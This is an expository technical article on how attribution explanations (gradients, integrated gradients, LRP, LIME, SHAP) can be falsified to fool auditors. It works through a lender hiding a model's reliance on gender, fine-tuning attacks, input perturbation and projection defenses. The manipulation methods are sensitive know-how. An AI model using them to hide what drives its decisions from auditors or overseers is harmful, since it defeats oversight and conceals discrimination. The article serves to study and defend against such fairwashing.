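# What It Costs to Falsify Gradient and Attribution Explanations: Accuracy, Effort and Detectability

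## Attribution explanations and the ways to falsify them

Attribution explanations are scores that divide a machine-learning model's prediction among the features of its input. For example, a model might predict the probability that a loan application will be approved. An attribution method would then give each field of the form a score, positive if the field raised the probability and negative if it lowered it. For a photograph, each pixel gets a score, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. These methods exist because neural networks and other complex models are often accurate but hard to interpret. Someone who controls the model or its input can falsify the scores, often while barely changing the predictions.

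A lender may have to show a regulator that its model does not decide by gender. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) uses a simple version of this case. The model has two features, gender, coded 1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and income, scaled to a similar range. It computes 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income and turns the result into a probability with the logistic function. A woman with a scaled income of 0.5 scores −0.85, a probability of about 0.30. A man with the same income scores 0.95, or about 0.72. An auditor (a regulator, a court expert or an outside researcher) cannot tell from the woman's rejection alone why the model rejected her. An attribution map, which lists each feature's contribution to this one prediction, would show gender at −0.9 and income at +0.05, giving the auditor evidence that the model relied mainly on gender.

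An attribution map that gives gender a score of zero is weaker evidence than one that gives it a high score, because another field, such as a first name, may still carry the same information. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, also warn that most attribution scores describe associations relative to a chosen reference, and support causal claims only under assumptions that studies rarely state. These limits apply even if nobody has tampered with the map. The worse problem is that the lender may supply the model, the data and the map, and could manipulate any of them.

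### The explainers

An explainer is the method that computes an attribution map, and eight explainers are relevant below. $f(x)$ is the model's score on an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, before any final conversion into a probability, and $\phi_i$ is the attribution of feature $i$.

The input gradient is the oldest and cheapest of the eight. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated an image classifier near one picture by a linear function and took the size of each pixel's slope as its importance:

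$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network computes all the slopes. The lender's model has the gradient (0.9, 0.1) for every applicant. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value, $\phi_i = x_i \, \partial f(x)/\partial x_i$. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero. The estimate is exact in a linear model, and it gives the attributions of −0.9 and +0.05 above.

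Slopes mislead where the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no credit to the only feature there is. Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the slopes along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

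$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(u(t)\big) \, dt, \qquad u(t) = (1 - t)\,x' + t\,x$$

Here $u(t)$ is the point a fraction $t$ of the way from the baseline to the input. With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 along half of a path of length 2, so the feature gets a score of 1, the whole change. In general the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. But the scores depend on which baseline someone chooses. Sarpong and Commey calculate that for the model $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point (1, 1), a baseline of (0, 0) splits the credit evenly, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives all of it to the second feature. Both results are correct for their baselines, so a lender has some room to shift blame through the choice of baseline without falsifying anything.

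Gradients can also jump about between images that look identical to a person. SmoothGrad, which Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, introduced to quieten this noise, averages the gradient over $n$ copies of the input with random noise added:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{\partial f(x + \epsilon_j)}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

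Some versions average the absolute values of the gradients instead of their signed values. This matters because the signed average estimates the exact gradient of a blurred copy of the model, while the absolute average is not the gradient of any blurred copy.

Two explainers work through the hidden layers. Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applies to convolutional networks, image models whose layers produce grids of activations called feature maps. It takes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map $A^k$, averages that gradient over the $Z$ positions in the grid to get a weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative values:

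$$L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial f}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The result is a coarse grid, 14 by 14 in some common networks, which software stretches over the picture.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output score and passes it backwards, keeping the total constant from layer to layer. In the basic rule of Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, a neuron $k$ holding relevance $R_k$ hands each neuron $i$ that feeds it a share in proportion to what $i$ contributed:

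$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of its connection to $k$. Each neuron adds up what it receives, and the sums at the input layer are the attribution map. Sources disagree on whether two networks that compute the same function always get the same LRP map. Sundararajan and colleagues offer a counterexample, while Sarpong and Commey say the maps always match, but only for standard rules on particular architectures. An auditor should probably assume the worse case, in which somebody could rewrite a network to change its LRP map without changing any output. Gradients do not have this weakness, since they depend only on the function.

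LIME and SHAP never look inside the model. LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes many altered copies of the case by switching random subsets of its features off, asks the model for a prediction on each copy, and fits a linear model $g$ with only a few non-zero coefficients to the answers. Copies close to the original count for more. The fit minimises

$$\sum_z \pi_x(z) \, \big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2$$

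where $\pi_x(z)$ is the closeness weight and $z'$ records which features of the copy $z$ are on. The coefficients of $g$ are the attributions.

SHAP borrows the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the form that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave it, the players are features:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|! \, (d - |S| - 1)!}{d!} \, \big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

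$F$ is the full set of features, and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. A feature's score is the change in the expected prediction when that feature is revealed, averaged over all orders in which the features can be revealed one at a time. Computing the scores exactly requires $v(S)$ for all $2^d$ subsets, so Lundberg and Lee also propose Kernel SHAP, which estimates the scores with a weighted regression much like LIME's. To estimate $v(S)$, software commonly fills in the unknown features from a sample of reference data, as if features were independent. This can produce applicants who could not exist, such as one with a pensioner's age and a student's job.

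| Explainer | What it reads | What the user must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Derivatives at the input | Signed or absolute values |
| Gradient times input | Derivatives at the input | Where zero lies on each feature's scale |
| Integrated gradients | Derivatives along a path | Baseline |
| SmoothGrad | Derivatives at noisy copies | Noise level, number of copies |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | Layer |
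| LRP | All activations and weights | Propagation rule for each layer |
| LIME | Predictions only | How to alter the case, closeness weight |
| SHAP (Kernel SHAP) | Predictions only | Reference data |

The first six methods use the model's internals and the last two only query it. The division is not strict, because someone limited to queries can estimate a gradient by changing each feature slightly in turn, provided the service returns a numerical score and not just yes or no. It matters because it affects what a manipulator has to change. Fooling an input gradient means changing the model's slopes at real inputs, whereas to fool LIME or SHAP it can be enough to control the model's answers on the artificial inputs that those explainers generate.

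### Four things a manipulator can falsify

*Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) sorts attacks by whether the attacker changes the data, the model or the explanation. "Data" covers both the case being explained and the sample the explainer draws on. Different people control those two, so it helps to count them separately, for four targets in total.

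Model manipulation replaces $f$ with a model $\tilde f$ that gives nearly the same predictions but different attribution maps. The owner can do this, and so can a contractor who trains the model for the owner. Anders and colleagues prove that, if real data fill only a thin slice of the input space, there is always a model that gives the same predictions on that slice but has almost any desired gradient map.

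Input manipulation changes the input but not the model. The attacker replaces $x$ with an $x'$ so close to it that the prediction stays the same and a person notices nothing, but the attribution map changes. Anyone who handles the input before it reaches the model could do this, including an applicant or a data supplier. Many of these attacks need the model's gradients to find the right change, though some only need to query the model. This attack can't change the input gradient of the lender's two-feature model, because that model's slopes are the same everywhere, but neural networks lack this protection.

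A surrogate is a simple, readable model, such as a short list of rules, that an owner offers as the explanation of a complex one. The falsifier is nearly always the owner, who keeps the unfair model running and shows the auditor a surrogate that never mentions gender. Since 2019 researchers have called this fairwashing, which means making an unfair model appear fair through falsified or selected explanations. A remote service can do the same for single decisions by giving a rejected customer reasons taken from a different, fairer model.

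The remaining way to falsify an explanation is to change the data given to the explainer, and the lender's case shows that this can take little effort. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, and with features treated as independent, SHAP reduces to $w_i (x_i - \mathrm{E}[x_i])$, where the expectation is the feature's average in the reference data. If half the reference applicants are women, the average of the gender feature is 0 and the rejected woman's gender score is −0.9. If 80% are women, the score shrinks to −0.36. If all of them are women, the score is zero, even though the model, the applicant and the SHAP software are unchanged. Whoever draws the sample can do this, which usually means the owner but could also mean a junior analyst or an outside data provider.

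Some attacks combine targets. In a backdoor attack, the manipulator trains the model to produce a false map only when the input carries a secret mark, such as a small sticker in a photograph.

### What the auditor can see

How much of this an auditor could notice depends on access, and three levels are enough to sort the cases.

An auditor who gets only explanations receives decisions and their maps, or a surrogate, and has to trust the lender about where they came from. The auditor can still compare maps for similar applicants or, if the lender discloses its scores, test whether integrated gradients add up to the difference in scores. Falsified explanations pass both checks if they are consistent.

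An auditor with query access can choose inputs and see the model's predictions. They can then run LIME or SHAP with their own reference data, which the owner cannot manipulate. They can also test the model more directly, without an attribution map, by resubmitting the rejected woman's application as a man's, which raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.72. This test is harder to design when gender acts through other fields or when the input is a photograph. Queries also do not establish that the owner uses the same model to make decisions about real customers.

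An auditor with the weights and training data can run any explainer, inspect the network layer by layer, and train a comparison model on the same data. Someone must still confirm that the files match the system in use.

### Three costs and three verdicts

The first measure is accuracy loss. Let $f$ be the model that the manipulator would have used without an audit, and $\tilde f$ the manipulated one. The accuracy loss is the accuracy of $f$ minus the accuracy of $\tilde f$ on the same held-out data, in percentage points. Two yes-or-no models that are each right 80% of the time can still disagree on up to 40% of cases, so the share of changed predictions should be reported alongside the accuracy loss. For input manipulation, which leaves the model unchanged, that share is the entire loss. For a surrogate, the loss is the drop in fidelity from the best honest surrogate of the same size, where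 fidelity is the share of cases on which a surrogate gives the same prediction as the model it explains.

Effort covers the compute, data, skill, access and upkeep that a manipulation requires. Money is their only common unit. Upkeep is easy to overlook, but a lender that retrains its model every quarter may have to repeat the manipulation each time.

The third cost is the trace, a measurable difference between a manipulated model, input or data sample and an honest one. Its usefulness depends on the test used to detect it, and judging that test requires both the share of manipulators it catches and the share of honest parties it wrongly flags. Suppose a test catches 90% of manipulated models and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and one lender in a hundred cheats. Then only about 15% of the flagged lenders are cheating. A trace also matters less if an adaptive manipulator, one who knows the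 test and optimises against it, can remove it.

Each cost can earn one of three verdicts. It deters if the manipulator, having weighed it, does not try. The proper comparison is with the price of honesty. A lender could pass its audit by making the model fair, at some loss $H$. Falsifying costs $C$ in accuracy and effort, plus a penalty $P$ if the auditor catches it, which happens with probability $p$. A lender that cares only about money cheats when

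$$C + pP < H$$

A cost exposes a manipulator if they go ahead despite it and the auditor catches them, using only the access the auditor has and without accusing honest lenders too often. If the manipulator goes ahead and is not caught, the cost is a nuisance. Whether a cost exposes or is a nuisance depends on the setting. For example, a trace detectable only in the model's weights can expose a lender whose regulator demands the weights, but is only a nuisance to a lender whose regulator sees only attribution maps.

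## Why a model can keep its predictions and change its gradients

The lender can make gender almost disappear from its attribution maps by adding one redundant field to the application form. Anders and colleagues use the tax each applicant paid and assume a flat rate of 40%, so taxes equal 0.4 × income for everybody. The original model's weights on gender, income and taxes are (0.9, 0.1, 0), so it ignores the new field and its decisions stay the same.

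Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the lender can add any multiple $\lambda$ of that expression to the score without changing any decisions. The weights become $(0.9,\; 0.1 + 0.4\lambda,\; -\lambda)$. Anders and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1000, which gives (0.9, 400.1, −1000). The woman with a scaled income of 0.5 paid 0.2 in tax on the same scale, and her attributions change as follows.

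| | Gender | Income | Taxes | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient, original model | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | |
| Input gradient, manipulated model | 0.9 | 400.1 | −1000 | |
| Gradient times input, original model | −0.9 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Gradient times input, manipulated model | −0.9 | 200.05 | −200 | −0.85 |

Her probability of approval is still 0.30. But attribution charts usually show relative sizes, and Anders and colleagues scale each map so that the absolute values of its scores add up to one. On that scale, gender's share of the gradient-times-input map falls from 95% to 0.2%. To an auditor, the model's output would seem to depend almost entirely on income weighed against taxes.

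An auditor can still uncover gender's influence by adding up the financial fields, because their two huge scores cancel to +0.05 while the raw gender score remains −0.9. A lender could hide that influence better with a field that duplicates gender, such as a title of Mr or Ms coded in the same way. Moving the weight of 0.9 from gender to title changes no decision and makes gender's attribution exactly zero.

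The tax trick doesn't reduce accuracy as long as everyone follows the 40% rule, but it gives absurd results for anyone who doesn't. Raising taxes by 0.01, with income unchanged, lowers the score by 10. For a man with an income of 0.5, the probability would drop from 0.72 to about 0.0001. Lowering taxes by 0.01 would raise the woman's probability from 0.30 to 0.9999. On this scale, 0.01 is one percent of the highest income in the data, and a tax allowance or a typing error could easily be that large.

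The lender can reduce this effect by choosing a smaller $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$ the weights are (0.9, 4.1, −10). Gender's share of the input gradient is 6%, compared with 90% in the original model, and the same slip of 0.01 moves the score by only 0.1. An auditor with query access could look for large score changes off the data, but their size depends partly on how far the manipulator reduces gender's share of the gradient.

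### The free-direction theorem

The tax rule is a simple case of a much wider freedom to change a model's gradients while keeping its predictions on real data. Let $D$, rather than $d$, now stand for the number of input features, and let $d$ be the dimension of the data manifold, the thin set of inputs on which real data lie. For photographs, $D$ counts the pixel values, and $d$ counts the independent ways in which a real photograph can change slightly and still look real. At any real input, $d$ directions run along the manifold and the other $D - d$ lead off it. The model's predictions on real data fix its slopes along the manifold, but the other slopes can change without affecting those predictions because no real data lie in those directions.

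Anders and colleagues prove this by building the second model. Around any real input they choose coordinates $u_1, \dots, u_D$ in which the manifold is the set where $u_{d+1}, \dots, u_D$ are all zero. Then they define

$$\tilde f(u) = f(u_1, \dots, u_d) + \sum_{i=d+1}^{D} v_i(u_1, \dots, u_d)\, u_i$$

On the manifold, the added terms are zero, so $\tilde f$ equals $f$. But the slope of $\tilde f$ in direction $i$ is $v_i$, which the manipulator can choose freely. The loan example has one such direction, $u_3$ = 0.4 × income − taxes, and $v_3$ is 1000.

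A curved manifold may need many overlapping patches of this kind. The proof blends them with smooth weights that add up to one everywhere. All the patches have the same values on the manifold, so blending them preserves those values. The slopes of the weights add up to zero, so blending also preserves the chosen slopes there.

The remaining step is to count the error. Suppose the manipulator wants the gradient map to look like some target map $h$, and sets the free slopes equal to the target's components in those directions. Multiplying a whole map by a constant does not change which features look important, so Anders and colleagues rescale both maps until every component lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The mean squared error is then

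$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\big(\partial_i f - h_i\big)^2 + \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=d+1}^{D}\big(\partial_i \tilde f - h_i\big)^2 \;\le\; \frac{d}{D}$$

Each term in the first sum is at most 1, and every term in the second is zero. The same bound holds for gradient times input, if the relevant input values are not zero, and for a basic form of LRP. The proof does not cover integrated gradients, whose path from the baseline usually runs through inputs unlike real data.

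The quality of the forgery that the bound guarantees depends on $d$, which nobody knows exactly. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. For ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 150,528 pixel values each, they estimated between 26 and 43 dimensions, which puts the bound, $d/D$, below 0.0003. Their highest estimates were 26 for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 13 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which give bounds of about 0.008 and 0.017.

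These figures are probably too low. *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold* (Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues, 2022) tested the neighbour method on artificial images with exactly 100 dimensions and got estimates between 34 and 40. The paper's own method, which uses a trained image generator, gave 66 dimensions for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. With 152 dimensions and 784 pixels, the bound rises to 0.19, which guarantees very little because a map of all zeros is never more than 0.25 away from any target on this scale. The argument still holds for ImageNet, where the bound would be about 0.003 even if the true dimension were ten times the estimate.

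### Why honest gradients are already partly arbitrary

The free directions would matter less if ordinary training left them at zero, but it doesn't. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied small networks trained on data that lie in a flat subspace. Each training step changes a neuron's input weights only along the data. Whatever part of the weights points off the data therefore keeps the random value it had before training began. They prove that, with high probability, the off-data part of the gradient has a length of at least

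$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{D-d}{2D}}$$

where $k/m$ is the share of neurons active on the input. If half of them are active and $d$ is tiny compared with $D$, the length is at least about 0.5, however well the network predicts. Starting from smaller random weights, or penalising large weights during training, shrinks it.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured the same thing in image classifiers. They generated a version of MNIST that lies on a known 10-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional pixel space. In a normally trained network, the part of the gradient along the manifold averaged 0.31 of the full gradient's length, compared with 0.10 for a random vector. In squared length, roughly a tenth of an unmanipulated map therefore came from directions that the data constrain. The fraction along the manifold rose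 early in training and then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely. Training the network to resist adversarial changes to its inputs raised the average to 0.68. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) likewise reports that the gradients of a classifier's loss often point away from the estimated manifold.

A manipulator mostly overwrites a part of the explanation map that was already noise, so a strange-looking map gives an auditor only weak evidence of tampering.

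### When the assumptions fail

The theorem assumes that real data lie exactly on the manifold. If an applicant or a photograph lies a small distance off it, the term that the manipulator added is no longer zero and changes the output by roughly that distance times the added slope. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, prove a matching result that, for small random noise, the off-manifold share of a model's squared gradient equals the share of its response to noise that comes from off-manifold directions. In the loan example, that share is 0.2% for the original model and more than 99.999% for the manipulated one. Independent errors of about 0.001 in every field would typically move the original score by 0.0009 and the manipulated score by 1.1, more than the entire weight on gender.

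So when the data are noisy, a manipulation that would otherwise leave accuracy unchanged reduces it, and larger falsified slopes reduce it more. Real images are noisy in this sense, at least if the manifold is flat. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 flat directions capture 90% of the variation in CIFAR-10, and 216 capture 95%. A curved manifold may fit better, but probably not perfectly.

The next assumption is that $d$ is much smaller than $D$. If real data filled the whole input space, there would be no free directions. *Sobolev Training for Neural Networks* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2017) proves that, in this case, no smooth function can come arbitrarily close both to a model's values and to a gradient map that differs from the model's own. Tables of loan applications are closer to this case than photographs are. With three features and two-dimensional data, the theorem's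 bound is 0.67, which is too weak to be useful. The tax trick still works because the lender makes the one free slope very large, and the chart's scaling then shrinks everything else. One redundant column is enough, and real forms have many, such as annual salary listed alongside monthly salary.

Last, the theorem shows only that a suitable function exists, and a network of a given size may be unable to represent it. But Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that a wide enough network with one hidden layer can approximate the values and gradients of any smooth function simultaneously. Experiments are needed to show whether an ordinary network can do this after ordinary training.

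### The experiments on images

Anders and colleagues took the idea from earlier work that had fine-tuned ImageNet models to change their explanations. They started from a trained network $f$ and fine-tuned a copy $\tilde f$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \big\| f(x_i) - \tilde f(x_i) \big\|^2 + \gamma \sum_i \big\| \tilde\phi(x_i) - h \big\|^2$$

where the sums run over the training images, $f(x_i)$ is the list of class scores and $\tilde\phi(x_i)$ is the copy's attribution map. The first term penalises changes in the scores, and the second penalises distance from the target map $h$. They set the weight $\gamma$ to 4 and used the same target for every image, a picture of the number 42. The networks were a small convolutional one for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and a larger standard one called VGG16 for CIFAR-10.

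On test images not used in fine-tuning, the falsified maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical. A single manipulated network falsified the maps from the input gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, although there was no proof that this was possible for integrated gradients. The mean squared change in the output probabilities was on the order of 0.001.

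Anders and colleagues report that accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. Their detailed results show that this figure is about right for the two easier datasets but too low for CIFAR-10. The ranges below cover networks manipulated for each of four explainers (the three above and LRP).

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after manipulation | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.01–0.13 |
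| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.04–0.24 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.39–0.94 |

Even the largest of these accuracy losses would be hard for an outside auditor to notice, because the auditor normally has no original model to compare with and 91.5% is an unremarkable score for CIFAR-10. But the experiments are stronger evidence that explanations can be controlled than that the manipulation can be hidden, since anyone who saw a 42 in the map for every image would be suspicious. A real manipulator would want a plausible map that differs for each image, and these experiments did not test how much accuracy the model would lose by producing one.

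### Projecting the map back onto the data

If the forgery sits in the off-manifold directions, the auditor can delete those directions. Anders and colleagues call the result a tangent-space-projected explanation. Let $P$ be the matrix that keeps the part of a vector along the manifold at $x$ and removes the rest. The projected map is

$$\hat\phi(x) = P\,\nabla f(x)$$

This map is the same for every model $\tilde f$ that agrees with $f$ on the manifold. Take any path $c(s)$ that stays on the manifold and passes through $x$. Since $f(c(s)) = \tilde f(c(s))$ all along the path, differentiating gives $\nabla f \cdot c' = \nabla \tilde f \cdot c'$. This is true for every direction along the manifold, so $P\,\nabla f = P\,\nabla \tilde f$.

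In the loan example, the only direction to remove is $n = (0,\, 0.4,\, -1)$, whose squared length is 1.16. The projection of a weight vector $w$ is

$$Pw = w - \frac{w \cdot n}{1.16}\, n$$

For the original weights, $w \cdot n$ is 0.04, and the projected map is (0.9, 0.086, 0.034). For the manipulated weights, $w \cdot n$ is 1160.04, and subtracting about 1000.03 times $n$ leaves the same map, so gender again ranks first. Multiplying the map by the woman's inputs gives −0.9, +0.043 and +0.007, which add up to the correct −0.85.

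Projection also slightly changes the original model's map, giving taxes 0.034 although the model never used them. Taxes are a fixed fraction of income, so data from real applicants can't show which of the two a model uses. Projection likewise splits weight between title and gender, so moving it all to title no longer hides the model's use of gender. A model that puts 0.9 on title and nothing on gender has a projected map of 0.45 for each. But a lender could lower each score by adding more copies of the field. With ten identical fields, each would get only 0.09, about as much as income.

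### What the projection costs the auditor

The auditor has to know the manifold, and outside toy examples that means estimating it from data. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues found each image's nearest neighbours in the training set and fitted a 30-dimensional plane through them. This fails for CIFAR-10, where an image's nearest neighbours often show something else. For that dataset, they trained one autoencoder per class. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. They then calculated how each rebuilt image responds to small changes in its code, and kept the strongest directions of change. This took about 48 hours on four Tesla P100 graphics processors for images of 32 by 32 pixels. They describe doing the same for ImageNet as challenging and computationally demanding.

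Those processors date from 2016, and methods have improved too. *GeoEdit* (2026), an image-editing paper, avoids the slow derivative calculations by sending small random changes through an image generator and finding the directions along the manifold from how the pictures spread out. Kohli (2025), in *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, uses the structure of the whole dataset instead of small neighbourhoods, which makes the estimates much less sensitive to noise. An auditor would still have to show that such estimates are good enough to judge an explanation. The auditor would also have to choose the number of dimensions carefully, because projecting onto too few removes genuine parts of the explanation and projecting onto too many lets some of the forgery through. A plane of 30 dimensions looks small next to the 66 to 152 that Stanczuk and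 colleagues found for MNIST digits.

An adaptive manipulator would attack the projected map directly. Anders and colleagues tried this on MNIST and FashionMNIST by putting the projected map into the second term of the loss. The falsified projected maps stayed much less similar to the target than falsified ordinary maps did, and raising $\gamma$ from 4 to 9 on FashionMNIST did not change this. The result is encouraging, but they kept the other training settings of the original attack, and a determined manipulator would tune them. Projection also gives no guarantee in real audits, because they use a finite number of cases. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that on any finite set of points a network can match any values and any gradients at once, including gradients along the manifold. The function such a network computes would have to bend sharply between neighbouring cases, so the protection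 depends on how hard it is to train a network that maintains both its predictions and its falsified gradients on new data.

A feature with only a few possible values offers a simpler way to change gradients while keeping predictions. Write $z$ for the gender code, and suppose the lender replaces the term $0.9z$ in its score with $0.9\,(3z - z^3)/2$. The new term has the same values as the old one at $z = 1$ and $z = -1$, so every decision is unchanged, but its slope at both points is zero. The gradient map therefore gives gender no weight. The projected map also gives it none, because real applicants occupy only the two edges of the plane and their predictions do not fix the slope across it. The new score is also smooth and has no extreme weights, unlike the one with weights of 400.1 and −1000. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would still give the woman's gender −0.9, because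 the path passes through values between −1 and 1. Resubmitting her application as a man's would also reveal that the model uses gender.

Classifiers with several classes have another weak point, because they usually turn class scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the scores. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, on the data and off it. The gradient of each score can still become anything, including along the manifold, so the projection gives no protection. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this with a small alteration that makes all the scores of an image classifier depend heavily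 on one corner of its last feature maps. The forgery does not reduce accuracy, and queries cannot detect it if the model returns only probabilities. It works because explanations are conventionally computed from the scores before the softmax. An auditor can remove the added function by explaining the probabilities instead, or the difference between two classes' scores.

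## Changing the input instead of the model

An applicant who cannot retrain the lender's model can still falsify its explanations by slightly altering the application, which is a form of input manipulation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) gives a credit example in which a customer discredits a decision by adjusting the inputs until the explanation map attributes the decision to a feature the lender is not allowed to use. Model manipulation relies on directions in which real data don't constrain the model's gradients, but input manipulation doesn't need them because the gradients of an ordinary trained network already differ sharply between nearby inputs.

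Suppose a model scores risk as the larger of two figures, the applicant's debt $x_1$ and age $x_2$, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$

The second form is a tiny neural network with one ReLU, a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. An applicant with a debt of 1.00 and an age of 0.99 scores 1.00. Only debt affects the score at that point, so the input gradient is (1, 0). If the form instead shows a debt of 0.99 and an age of 1.00, the score is still 1.00, but the gradient is (0, 1) and the map attributes the score to age alone.

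The inputs that score exactly 1.00 form a line with a right-angled corner at (1, 1). The gradient is always perpendicular to that line, so moving the input around the corner turns the gradient by 90 degrees. Both maps are correct for their own inputs, but an auditor who sees only one would misjudge a model that uses both features. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, argue that in real networks, too, the explainer measures the slope correctly and the fragility comes from the network.

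### Searching for the false map

A network that classifies photographs has a great many such corners, and the manipulator has to find a useful one. Ghorbani and colleagues write the task as a constrained optimisation, where $\phi$ is the attribution map and $\delta$ is the change to the image:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\phi(x),\, \phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \;\text{ and the same predicted class}$$

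$D$ measures how much the map has changed, and $\epsilon$ caps the change in any one pixel value. There are three versions of $D$. One increases when the pixels that originally ranked highest get lower scores, another when the map's centre of mass moves, and a third when scores concentrate in a region that the attacker has picked. The algorithm moves every pixel a small fixed step in the direction that raises $D$, trims any change larger than $\epsilon$, and repeats this 300 times. It then keeps the image whose map changed most among those whose predicted class stayed the same.

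On 512 ImageNet photographs, the attacks that demoted the top pixels or moved the centre of mass disrupted the maps far more than random noise of the same size did. In one example of the attack on a chosen region, the network still classified the image as a trailer truck, but the map highlighted a cloud above the truck. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three explainers to fool. Even with random noise that changed each pixel value by 8 levels out of 255, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. The overall shape of the map changed much less, so this overlap score probably exaggerates what a viewer would notice.

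Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and reproduced a complete target map $h$. They searched for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x') = \big\| \phi(x') - h \big\|^2 + \gamma \, \big\| f(x') - f(x) \big\|^2$$

The first term of the loss pulls the map toward the target, and the second keeps all the class scores near their original values. Only the pixels change here, whereas Anders and colleagues later used the same two terms to fine-tune a model's weights. The loss has no term for the size of the change to the pixels, so Dombrowski and colleagues measured it afterwards.

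A ReLU network creates a technical problem for both attacks. Between corners its slopes are constant, so a tiny change to the image leaves the gradient map exactly as it was, and the optimiser cannot tell which way to go. The attackers therefore replace each ReLU during the search with softplus, a rounded version of it:

$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln\big(1 + e^{\beta z}\big)$$

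A larger $\beta$ makes the curve less rounded and closer to ReLU. After the search, they test the altered image on the original network.

Dombrowski and colleagues altered 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explainers, including the input gradient, integrated gradients and LRP, to make each photograph's map match that of another, randomly chosen photograph. For example, the altered image of a dog received the map of a cat. The false maps closely resembled their targets, the predicted class never changed, and the median change in the network's output was about 0.001. Results were comparable for three other image networks.

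### The curvature bound

Dombrowski and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such an attack can move the gradient map. Let $S$ be the surface of all inputs with the same output, like the bent line in the loan example. Let $n(x)$ be the gradient scaled to length one, which keeps the relative importance of the features. For a softplus network and two nearby inputs on $S$,

$$\| n(x) - n(x') \| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}| \; d_S(x, x') \;\le\; \beta\, C \; d_S(x, x')$$

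Here $d_S$ is the length of the shortest route between the two inputs along the surface, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the surface's strongest curvature in that neighbourhood. The constant $C$ grows with the network's weights and also if the gradient becomes very short somewhere nearby.

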